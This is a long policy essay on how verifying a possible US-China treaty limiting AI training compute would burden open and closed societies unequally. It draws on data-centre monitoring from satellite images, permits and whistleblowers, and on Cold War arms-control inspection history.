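# The unequal burden of AI treaty verification on open and closed societies

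## What an AI treaty would check and who would carry the burden

Verification is how the parties to a treaty judge whether the others are complying. A treaty limiting advanced artificial intelligence would need a great deal of it, because the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, distrust each other, and the work the treaty would limit happens inside data centres that look much alike from outside.

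An old worry in arms control is that verification burdens some parties more than others. A country with a free press, published company accounts and independent courts finds it hard to hide a violation or ignore a treaty it has signed, while a dictatorship may be able to do both. Critics of AI treaties have revived this worry. The opposite view is that a government that rules by secrecy has more to fear from foreign inspectors. Which side carries the greater burden depends largely on what the treaty checks and what counts as a burden.

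No such treaty exists, and in December 2026 diplomacy is far from producing one. The current US–China dialogue on AI began at a summit in Beijing in May, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks it among that meeting's most important results. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that he presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks. Within a week both governments had announced the dialogue and an incident channel in nearly identical texts, which ChinaTechNews.com staff (2026) quote side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19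 November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China, in its official summary, asked that AI remain under human control. Euronews summarised the difference between the two men in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. Neither government has accepted any verified limit. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

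The pressure for something stronger comes partly from inside the industry. In late July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

### The reference case

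AI systems get their abilities from training, a very long calculation that adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, inside a model. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips. The chips and the calculations done on them are called compute. Treaty proposals tend to start with compute because, of all the ingredients of AI development, it comes closest to something an inspector could count.

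An AI treaty might have two rules. Each party must declare every cluster of AI chips above a certain size, and anyone on its territory who carries out a training run above a certain size must declare it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit whose researchers regard superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000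 in 2025. At half its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a cluster of that size would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years, so training a banned model at a single site without exceeding the cluster limit would take years.

These limits are severe. By the draft's own figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the ceiling. The reference case is milder because it bans only undeclared runs, and it leaves the thresholds open. The burden depends heavily on where they are set, since low thresholds would bring university departments and small companies under inspection, while high ones would limit inspections to a few very large sites.

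Checking begins with a declaration in which each government states where its large clusters are, how many chips of each type they contain, who owns them and which large training runs the owners plan. A national authority, the domestic agency responsible for the treaty, collects this information from companies and public bodies. Any large cluster missing from the declaration is a violation, so the other side does not need to find out what its chips were calculating.

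The other parties then compare the declaration with what they can learn from a distance. They can gather some of this information without anyone's permission, through unilateral monitoring, which arms controllers call "national technical means". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five such methods: satellite and infrared imaging, monitoring of power consumption, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. It also lists ways to evade each of them. A state can put a data centre underground or inside a power station, buy through shell companies, or make its own chips.

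Other remote methods need cooperation from the monitored state or from chip makers. A chip might report its location or send an attestation, which is a cryptographically signed report of what the chip is or what it has run. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguish between checking where chips are, who is using them, and what they are being used for. At a declared site, the use is difficult to check because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for paying customers.

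On-site inspectors would therefore count the chips at a declared site, compare the count with the declaration, read activity logs and talk to staff. Wasil and colleagues also envisage visits to chip factories and to AI developers, where inspectors might audit training records and perhaps review code. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips at first, until tamper-resistant hardware can do some of the work. That first phase could last a while. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese, American and European researchers, concede that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors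 and satellites.

Suppose satellite images show an undeclared building with the cooling and power supply of a large cluster. The state that spotted it asks for an explanation and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, requests a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, whether declared or not. The host may invoke managed access, rules that let it shield unrelated secrets (by covering equipment, say) while still answering the inspectors' question. Refusing entry would be suspicious but would prove nothing. Scher and colleagues mention sanctions and visa bans as the penalties that come next, with action to disrupt the forbidden project as a last resort. Their draft puts both the United States and China on the council that governs the agreement, so either country would sit on the body hearing an accusation against it. Unsurprisingly, the draft also leaves ample room for each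 country to gather its own intelligence.

Whether any of this deters cheating depends on the detection probability, the chance that somebody notices a violation within a given period. The length of that period matters as much as the probability, because a training run may take only months and Wasil and colleagues want the warning to arrive before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

### Open and closed societies

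A society is open to the extent that outsiders can learn about the state from its press, courts, markets and citizens. A country can be more open in some domains than in others.

Thorbecke, writing about Chinese AI companies, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that only 3.6 per cent came with a published safety report. Yet in the autumn of 2026 the Chinese company Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with evaluations by outsiders. Several Chinese developers also publish the weights of strong models, while the leading American companies do not release the weights of their best models. American reporters, investors and local officials can find out a lot about a data centre's location and cost, but far less about how the company inside it trains its models.

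In the reference case, the domains that matter are chips, buildings and training runs. Published weights help only a little because they do not show where the model was trained or on how many chips.

### Four burdens

The "burden" of verification can mean any of four things, and a country can be heavily exposed to one and hardly at all to another.

The best-known burden is the exposure of secrets. Inspectors with enough access to confirm compliance can also see things that the treaty does not cover, such as the design of a data centre, military work on the same machines, or a training method valuable to competitors. Scher and colleagues admit that verification under their draft could leak sensitive information. The risk varies with the type of visit, from chip counts, which reveal little about algorithms, to code reviews, which could reveal nearly everything about them.

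Treaty inspections can conflict with laws that protect private parties from their own government. Private companies own most of the large American clusters, and the US constitution restricts searches of private premises. A president could therefore promise foreign inspectors access that the courts might block. Governments face much less of this risk where the ruling party stands above the courts.

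Commercial cost includes staff time, interrupted work, delayed products and customers who take their data elsewhere. The cost of checking is separate from the cost of the limit itself. Scher and colleagues expect that their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets and that the United States would give up its lead in AI, but most of that would follow from the ban on large training runs even if verification were free. The reference case bans much less and would cost less. The two costs become hard to separate only if the parties lack better tools and verify a limit by switching data centres off.

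American debates give the least attention to the danger verification poses to the ruling regime. Verification would bring in foreigners who travel at short notice, interview engineers and offer protected channels to whistleblowers. This may embarrass a democratic government, but it would weaken the rule of a government that depends on controlling what its citizens can say and to whom. The host government could also turn the monitoring against its own people, in which case the citizens would carry the burden and the regime might gain.

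### The claim and its rival

The current argument that the burden would be unequal comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July 2026 article from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank. They write that in the United States and allied countries "the rule of law generally stands ...". American companies would therefore mostly obey an AI treaty, and the Chinese leadership knows it. In China, they say, the Communist Party would make sure nobody obeyed. They add that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would benefit from a limit that slowed only the leading country. They argue that verification would make this worse, because a cheat would learn about the systems of the side that complies while keeping its own hidden. They cite Versailles and the Cold War as precedents, and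 recommend denying China the chips instead of pursuing treaties.

The claim can be made stronger by dropping the assumption of Chinese bad faith, because the burden would be unequal even if neither side ever cheated. Suppose both governments sign sincerely and are later tempted to cheat. An American official who wanted to hide a large cluster would need the silence of company lawyers, engineers, investors and a local power utility, any of whom might talk to a journalist or a court. A Chinese official would have fewer such people to fear. China would therefore get much of its confidence in American compliance without inspections. The United States would need intrusive inspections to be confident in Chinese compliance, and since treaties are reciprocal, it would have to open its own sites in return.

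Dodge and Hochberg's case against verification itself is weaker. They observe that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. (They note that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.) This is a good objection to a treaty on how people *use* AI, but the reference case limits training, which occupies large numbers of costly chips for weeks or months. They also argue that computing time can't be inspected or capped, yet their own policy depends on tracking chips. To show how badly present controls leak, they cite servers with restricted chips that allegedly passed through Singapore under false papers, and Chinese entities that sought the same chips through cloud services. Such leaks would be as much a problem for a policy of denial as for a treaty. Avellar and Grunewald think their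 methods for checking on exported chips could also help monitor an international agreement.

Thorbecke suggests that China's ruling party, preoccupied with control, has little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked. This is a columnist's judgement, and it is better evidence that China wants limits than that it would admit inspectors. Still, it makes the assumption that China would certainly cheat look too strong.

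The rival claim is that inspection threatens closed states more, because outsiders know less about them to begin with. A visit to an American site might only confirm what planning records and company accounts had shown, whereas a visit to a Chinese one could reveal the size of a programme that foreign analysts had only guessed at, quite apart from any danger to the regime. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported a related view among former officials, who expect even talks on AI safety to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Inspectors would presumably see more than diplomats do.

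The two claims are partly about different burdens. Verification would create legal conflicts mainly for open states and endanger the regime mainly in closed ones, and there is no obvious way to compare these burdens. The claims directly conflict over secrets, where which side loses more seems to depend on the kind of access inspectors get. An American laboratory's training methods are secret despite the country's free press, and if the laboratory is ahead, its methods are worth more to a rival, so visits to developers would harm the United States more. If inspectors only count chips, the loss depends on how well foreigners can already count them.

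## What outsiders can see of a country's AI computing without its consent

Several groups now count data centres and AI chips from public sources alone. Unilateral monitoring can find at least as much as they do, since an intelligence service can use the same sources as well as spies and better satellites. The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size, power use and ownership of the world's largest AI data centres.

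### An American site

A large American data centre usually becomes public knowledge before construction starts. The developer buys land and applies for building, water and air-quality permits, and local governments typically put these documents online. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much an air permit can reveal. Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and because the engines pollute, the owner must tell the regulator their number and power. Their total output is often close to the site's peak power demand, although some of the largest new sites have much less backup. The same application may include blueprints, the address, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

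Financial disclosures provide more information. Tax-relief agreements often become public, listed companies report their capital spending, and a developer that sells bonds must tell investors what it will build with the money. Builders and suppliers also often publicise their projects. For instance, the developer Crusoe published a corporate impact report that gave the power capacity and number of chips of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Neighbours who sue over noise or pollution add documents to the court record, and job adverts show roughly when an operator expects to open.

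Once construction starts, outsiders can rely on satellite images. They can distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its banks of cooling equipment outside or on the roof, its rows of backup generators, and the electrical substation close by. When the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch AI had little more than the name of a county. Its analysts searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found buildings beside it, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

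Outsiders can also estimate the size of a site from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. For each building at Abilene, they had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Thermal drone images can help show whether a finished building is running.

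Outsiders can learn little from public sources about what happens inside a data center. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from larger companies, and the terms for any one site are often secret, so analysts may not know who uses the chips. Some data centers are also hard to recognize from outside, such as Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious exterior fans and can hold tens of thousands of chips. Outsiders can still check the sites, chips and owners in an American declaration fairly well, but they can find almost no public evidence of the planned training runs.

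### A Chinese site

Public sources also record the construction of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. An official ceremony was held in October 2023, and satellite images then showed builders clearing land in three zones at once. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the later steps building by building. In June 2025 coloured smears appeared over the first building's cooling fans, a sign that they were turning, because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment. In May 2026 cars were parked outside a second building. In September the local government announced that another had finished its "completion acceptance filing", a step towards opening.

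*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from the cooling equipment and Huawei's chip sales that the campus was running about 113,000 Huawei chips. These are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is enough to prove that a very large cluster exists, but it is much too imprecise to check a chip count, since Huawei could leave tens of thousands of chips out of a declaration without contradicting the images. Part of this imprecision is not specific to China, because Epoch AI also has to infer the type and number of chips at most American sites.

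Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* notes that in December 2025 some of the chillers at Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, had snow in their fan holes. This suggests those chillers were off, because warm air from a running machine would have melted the snow.

Chinese officials and companies also publicise these projects. In August 2026, China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* reported that Envision Group had finished what the company calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility. Visitors driving through one industrial zone in Ulaanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia also spelled Ulanqab, can spot more than thirty data centres, according to The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*. *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a September tour of a campus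 there, planned for 800 MW, by a team from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip and data-centre industries. According to the website 3DTested, Bloomberg's reporters used investment documents, tenders and filings to uncover plans for 39 data centres with 115,000 Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China.

Public evidence about China's data centres is scarcest where the equivalent American evidence comes from investors and neighbours. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of that space. As Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) point out in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, ByteDance is private and files no annual report with American regulators. Several of its largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Only two Chinese data-centre landlords are listed in the United States, and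 since 2024 they have won barely a third of the orders from ByteDance and Alibaba. One of them, VNET, has a campus in Ulanqab where satellite images show four working buildings with 221 MW of computing. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* names ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips, but labels this "speculative". Everlyn and colleagues add that Chinese builders face hardly any public protest, which presumably also means fewer hearings and lawsuits, and that they routinely finish a 100 MW facility within twelve months. That speed gives analysts less time to get a clear satellite image of a site before it is finished.

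The reasons this information is public also differ, and that matters more for a treaty. American developers file for permits because the law requires it. Much of the public information about Chinese sites exists because local officials want to attract investment and companies want customers. A government that wanted to hide a site could simply tell them to stop, though satellite images would still be available.

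### How much the open datasets cover

In early December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. In the last week of November the database had 99 sites, with 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of power for computing. Most of the sites were American, including fifteen in Texas, and very few were Chinese. In September Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites, of which three were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a set of charts drawn from the same data. Globaia attributes the low number to the limits of open sources.

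Three Chinese sites in Epoch AI's database, Horinger, Zhangbei and VNET's campus in Ulanqab, together have 560 MW, or 3.6 per cent of the database's total. A fourth, Huawei's at Wuhu, would bring the share to roughly 5 per cent if it is about as large as the others. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's actual share of the world's AI computing, measured in power, at about 11 per cent, based on Epoch AI's data on chip ownership. The database therefore covers China less than half as well as it covers the world, even though it includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

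An older dataset, by contrast, covers China about as well as it covers the world as a whole. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) analysed several hundred clusters known by March 2025 and estimated that they made up between 10 and 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. The estimate for China was in the same range in every year from 2020 to 2024. The researchers could name a plausible machine for about two-thirds of the largest Chinese training runs, against about half of the largest worldwide. Coverage also varied between companies, and nationality explains little of that variation. The dataset contained 43 per cent of Meta's chips, 3 per cent of ByteDance's, under 5 per cent of Google's Nvidia chips, and none of Apple's, Amazon's or Tencent's. A company that rents out or sells computing gains from advertising its machines, while one that keeps them for itself has little reason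 to mention them.

The Chinese half of that comparison is shaky because the researchers had to divide what they found by a market-research firm's estimate of the national total. Everlyn and colleagues report that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. If the true total is larger than the firm's estimate, coverage was lower than calculated. The older dataset also included only about 2 per cent of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

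Effort and language explain some of the gap. Everlyn and colleagues say they have now mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities of all kinds, with over 24 GW of capacity, partly by reading sources that few foreigners had read. Both governments could easily afford such work.

More AI chips can be traced to an owner than to a building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips (78 per cent) to a particular company, but had located the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Epoch AI could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere, so most of the untraced chips were outside China. These figures come largely from sales records and will become less reliable as China makes more of its own chips.

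### Chinese information controls

China used to publish more about its supercomputers. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, the United States often sanctioned the institutions behind a new Chinese supercomputer after it was announced. China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the international ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. The export controls that the United States introduced that October gave owners another reason not to disclose their machines, especially if they contained smuggled chips.

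Foreign researchers then found that publishing their work could make them lose their sources. After American think tanks drew on Chinese websites, some of the pages they cited lost the relevant information, and others came to contain malware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* therefore leaves out the method used to find Chinese machines. In the public version of the data, Chinese clusters have no names and every number is rounded to one significant figure, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025). As a result, even researchers who have the data can't publish the evidence others would need to check their work.

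Access to databases narrowed at about the same time. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut foreign subscribers off from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks, and Wind, a financial data company, restricted what foreigners could see of company records. A revised Counter-Espionage Law followed in July 2023. It covers passing on any "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests but doesn't define those interests, so a list of chips in a private data centre could fall under it. The revised state-secrets law of 2024 added a looser category of "work secrets", information that is not formally secret but could do harm if it got out. Local researchers had reason to take all this seriously, because in March 2023 police had raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and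 detained five of its Chinese employees.

The measured effect on AI data is smaller than one might expect. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* records a dip in newly found Chinese systems in 2021 and 2022 and a recovery in 2024, with no lasting fall in coverage. The SemiAnalysis tour took place three years after the new law. But a government can leave vague laws unused while it is proud of its data centres, then suddenly use them to cut off information about those centres. A treaty that made some clusters illegal would give it an obvious reason to do so.

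### Insiders

An employee can report things that satellites can't detect, such as which model a cluster is training. Wasil and colleagues take as a precedent the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million.

Whistleblower rules for AI are newer and narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. A technician who had installed several thousand undeclared chips would probably have to rely on general whistleblower law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would add federal protection. In the European Union, the AI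 Act extends the whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act, and the European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

All of these rules protect people who report a company to their own authorities, such as an engineer who tells the US government that an American firm is hiding a cluster. If the government were hiding the cluster, an engineer who told a Chinese inspector about it could go to prison under the Espionage Act, and no current AI law would protect them. The engineer could still go to Congress, an inspector general or a newspaper, but at considerable personal risk.

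A Chinese engineer has none of these outlets, and passing state secrets to foreigners can carry the death penalty in the gravest cases. Leaks still happen. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, cited unnamed people familiar with the plan who said the developer DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 Huawei chips. They also said DeepSeek would use the chips to run its models and had no current plan to train on them, but outsiders cannot check this. Talking to a reporter about a lawful business plan is also far less dangerous than exposing a treaty violation ordered from above. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with staff because a determined government might stop employees from making contact, but interviews need the host's consent and are therefore a form of inspection.

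### Five channels or two

Suppose five independent sources could reveal a hidden site in an open society: satellite images, permits and power records, company finances, the press, and insiders. If each has a 30 per cent chance of revealing the site within a year, the chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or 17 per cent, so the chance of detection is 83 per cent. In a closed society, only satellite images and foreign spies could reveal the site. If each again has an independent 30 per cent chance, the chance that both fail is 0.7^2, or 49 per cent, so the chance of detection is 51 per cent.

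On these figures, a closed state is almost three times as likely as an open one to go unnoticed for the year. This is the simplest form of the unequal burden claim. The 30 per cent is only an illustration and may well be too high, because the database that covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing consists mostly of sites that nobody was trying to hide.

Independence is the weaker assumption. Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. That works only if the holes do not line up, and a government that builds a secret site will try to line them up. Suppose that some share of hidden sites, *b*, is invisible to every channel, perhaps because they are underground on military land and staffed by people sworn to secrecy. To keep each channel's average success at 30 per cent, its chance against the remaining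 sites has to be higher, namely 0.3/(1 − *b*). With *n* channels the detection probability becomes

(1 − *b*) × [1 − (1 − 0.3/(1 − *b*))^*n*].

| Share of hidden sites that no channel can see | Two channels | Five channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 83% |
| 30% | 47% | 66% |
| 50% | 42% | 49% |
| 70% | 30% | 30% |

If half of hidden sites are invisible to every channel, five channels detect 49 per cent of all hidden sites, slightly fewer than two independent channels would. Adding more channels cannot raise detection above 50 per cent.

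Both sides have blind spots of this kind. In China a single instruction could silence the local government, the press and the company together, so these three channels may really be one. In the United States a county clerk, a bond lawyer and a reporter answer to different people, so one can fail without the others as long as the site is commercial. If the site is classified, all three channels are lost at once. Satellite searches can also depend on news reports. Epoch AI's analysts found the Mississippi site from space only after learning from a newspaper where to look, and if such tips stopped, satellite searches would be less likely to succeed.

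### Physical traces and classified sites

Satellites can detect a data center's buildings and heat about as well in a closed country as in an open one. The Open Nuclear Network, a non-profit group, used commercial satellite images to spot new tunnels and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site and one of the most closed places in the country. Permits and company publications are not reliable enough to use alone, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one way to monitor future AI agreements. Even a state that tightly controls its press cannot stop foreign intelligence services from recruiting its officials or breaking into its computers.

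Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites may fail to tell a data centre from an ordinary building if it uses less than about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster just under that limit, running at half its peak speed (the assumption used earlier for sixteen chips), could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in nine or ten days and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight months.

Electricity use could expose smaller sites, at least to whoever runs the grid. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that even sixteen H100s draw as much power as about twenty American homes, and they draw it day and night. Utilities in the United States, Canada, Malaysia and Russia already catch hidden loads, mostly stolen power and unauthorised cryptocurrency mines. But these utilities read their own meters, while a foreign government would have to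 steal the readings or get them under a treaty. If the state owns both the grid and the hidden cluster, the grid company will not report it.

Whether a society is open or closed matters more when sites are too small for satellites to detect. In the example, losing satellites lowers the probability of detection from 83 to 76 per cent in the open society and from 51 to 30 per cent in the closed one. The open society's advantage is probably smaller than this suggests, because a small site employs fewer people and attracts less attention anywhere. A cheat would need many small sites to get a lot of computing, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the number of accomplices required as some reassurance. This is more reassuring in a country where accomplices can speak freely. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,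 prefer to track chips from the factory onwards, partly because secret data centres may be so hard to find.

Democracies also have closed areas. A cluster on an American military base needs no county building permit and can be funded from a classified budget, with no disclosures to bond investors. Reporters have often exposed secret American programmes, but sometimes only after years, which would be too late to stop a training run. Private computing is less hidden, since outsiders can find Google's buildings, but they often cannot tell what is inside and Google has no obligation to help. Foreigners can see a good deal of commercial sites above about 10 MW in both countries, with more detail in the United States. They may see almost nothing of a small site run by a security service in either country, and the main difference is that someone might eventually reveal the American site to the press.

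## The Cold War argument and the record of hidden weapons programmes

The claim that verification burdens open states more took its familiar form in the nuclear negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Shearer (1984), a US Air Force colonel, gave a careful version of it in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*. He pointed out that Soviet officials could monitor American compliance through congressional hearings, Pentagon reports, newspapers and trade journals such as *Aviation Week*. He thought it nearly impossible for an American government to develop and deploy a forbidden weapon in secret, because it would never get the money approved. American officials, by contrast, were monitoring a society that tightly controlled information. Shearer therefore found it understandable that Moscow resisted inspections, since it would have given up secrets and learned little in return.

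The imbalance could be expensive. The United States once planned to hide its MX missiles among a larger number of shelters so that an attacker would not know which ones to hit. The plan included ports in the shelter roofs, barriers to slow movement, and storage rules so that Soviet satellites could still count the missiles. Shearer put the cost of these measures at several billion dollars, although Soviet officials could have found the number of missiles in the congressional record. The measures were meant to set a standard in case the Soviet Union built a similar system.

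An American president also needed evidence he could publish, because he had to persuade the Senate and the public that the other side had cheated. A spy's report might convince him but be useless for persuading others, since releasing it could expose the spy.

Dewey (1987) put the argument more sharply in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. He wrote that the open and adversarial American political system forces Washington to comply with its treaties, and that Moscow knew this. His best example of Soviet concealment was a large missile-tracking radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which breached the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because nobody knew to look there. Dewey also worried that the starting count could be wrong. If the West believed Moscow had 440 launchers for a certain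 missile when it had 800, a cut of one half would leave 400, not 220. An AI treaty that relied on declared chip numbers would have the same weakness.

Dewey thought it extremely doubtful that the Soviet Union, with 98 per cent of its land closed to foreigners, would ever admit inspectors on the terms Washington was discussing. Less than four months later, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile plant and gave Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States.

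Shearer, unlike Dewey, expected Soviet resistance to soften, and he wanted the United States to invite Soviet inspectors even if Moscow offered nothing in return. If the visitors already knew most of what they would see, the host would lose little. But he warned that some inspections could help Soviet engineers catch up, and that American companies might object to showing proprietary work.

### Verification as a pretext

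The physicist Allan Krass thought the information gap was real but exaggerated. In *The politics of verification*, a chapter of his 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, he quoted William Colby, a former CIA director, who said that American intelligence had learned to penetrate Soviet secrecy.

Krass thought a second asymmetry mattered more. In Moscow, only a few people at the top had to find the evidence of compliance good enough, but in Washington a treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so people who disliked it for other reasons could attack its verification. President Nixon, for example, told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with several separately aimed warheads. His chief negotiator believed Nixon must have known the demand had little chance of being accepted. Scientists at the American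 weapons laboratories, which had an interest in continued nuclear testing, worked out ways the Soviets might evade a test ban.

The Soviets had not always refused inspection. In May 1955 they offered permanent control posts at ports, railway junctions, motorways and airfields from the first stage of disarmament. The American delegate welcomed the change, but his government broke off the talks and later withdrew its earlier proposals. In *Conclusion*, the final chapter of the SIPRI book, Krass called arguments about verification "surrogates" for deeper disagreements about military doctrine and arms control.

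This is persuasive about motives, but an opponent of a treaty can have a bad motive and still be right that nobody could verify it. Krass was also too confident when he concluded that neither superpower could seek a significant military advantage without a high risk of discovery. The Soviet Union had by then been running a forbidden biological weapons programme for ten years.

### Inspection as espionage

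Soviet negotiators argued that inspection without disarmament was spying. Krass thought they had a point, because the data that show compliance can also help an enemy aim its missiles. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower would let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. Eisenhower's government sincerely feared a surprise attack. But the United States already had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces first, and the flights would have supplied the main thing it lacked, accurate information on where those forces were.

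American officials also hoped that inspection would do more than verify compliance. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, found that US policy was based in good part on the belief that inspection would open Soviet society to what Eisenhower called "qualified observers". The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Shearer believed that the Soviet leadership feared invasion less than losing control at home and in Eastern Europe.

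A closed state may thus refuse inspectors because it is cheating, because it is weaker than it looks, or because it fears its own citizens, and the state that asked for the inspection cannot tell from the refusal which reason applies.

### Three inspections or seven

The dispute over a nuclear test ban best shows these fears. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors on Soviet soil. *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) set out the formula that Dean had used as chief American negotiator, which allowed one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists estimated no more than 60 events a year, which gave twelve inspections, while the Americans expected more events and wanted up to twenty inspections.

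The two sides came fairly close on the number of inspections a year. Khrushchev had offered three. In a joint letter of April 1963, preserved in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told him that they now needed only seven. Burr and Montford add that Kennedy would have considered six or even five.

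Part of the trouble was a private conversation in New York in the autumn of 1962, which left the Soviets believing that Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and Kennedy gave Khrushchev the same figure in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). In a later private note, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called the affair an honest misunderstanding.

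Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on the episode for AI treaties and argues that neither number came from a technical expert. Each, he writes, was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. That is mostly right, although the numbers did have technical consequences. Suppose that 60 unidentified events occur in a year, that one of them is a secret test, and that inspectors choose events at random and recognise any test they reach. Three inspections would catch the test with a probability of 3/60, or 5 per cent, and seven with a probability of 12 per cent. If ten of the 60 events are secret tests, the chance that *k* inspections catch at least one is

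1 − C(50, *k*) / C(60, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* events from *n*. This gives 43 per cent for three inspections and 74 per cent for seven. The four extra inspections would have done little against a single test but a lot against a testing programme. Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events and done better than this. But Dean also thought that a quota of three was really a quota of one, because the United States would never dare to use up its last inspections.

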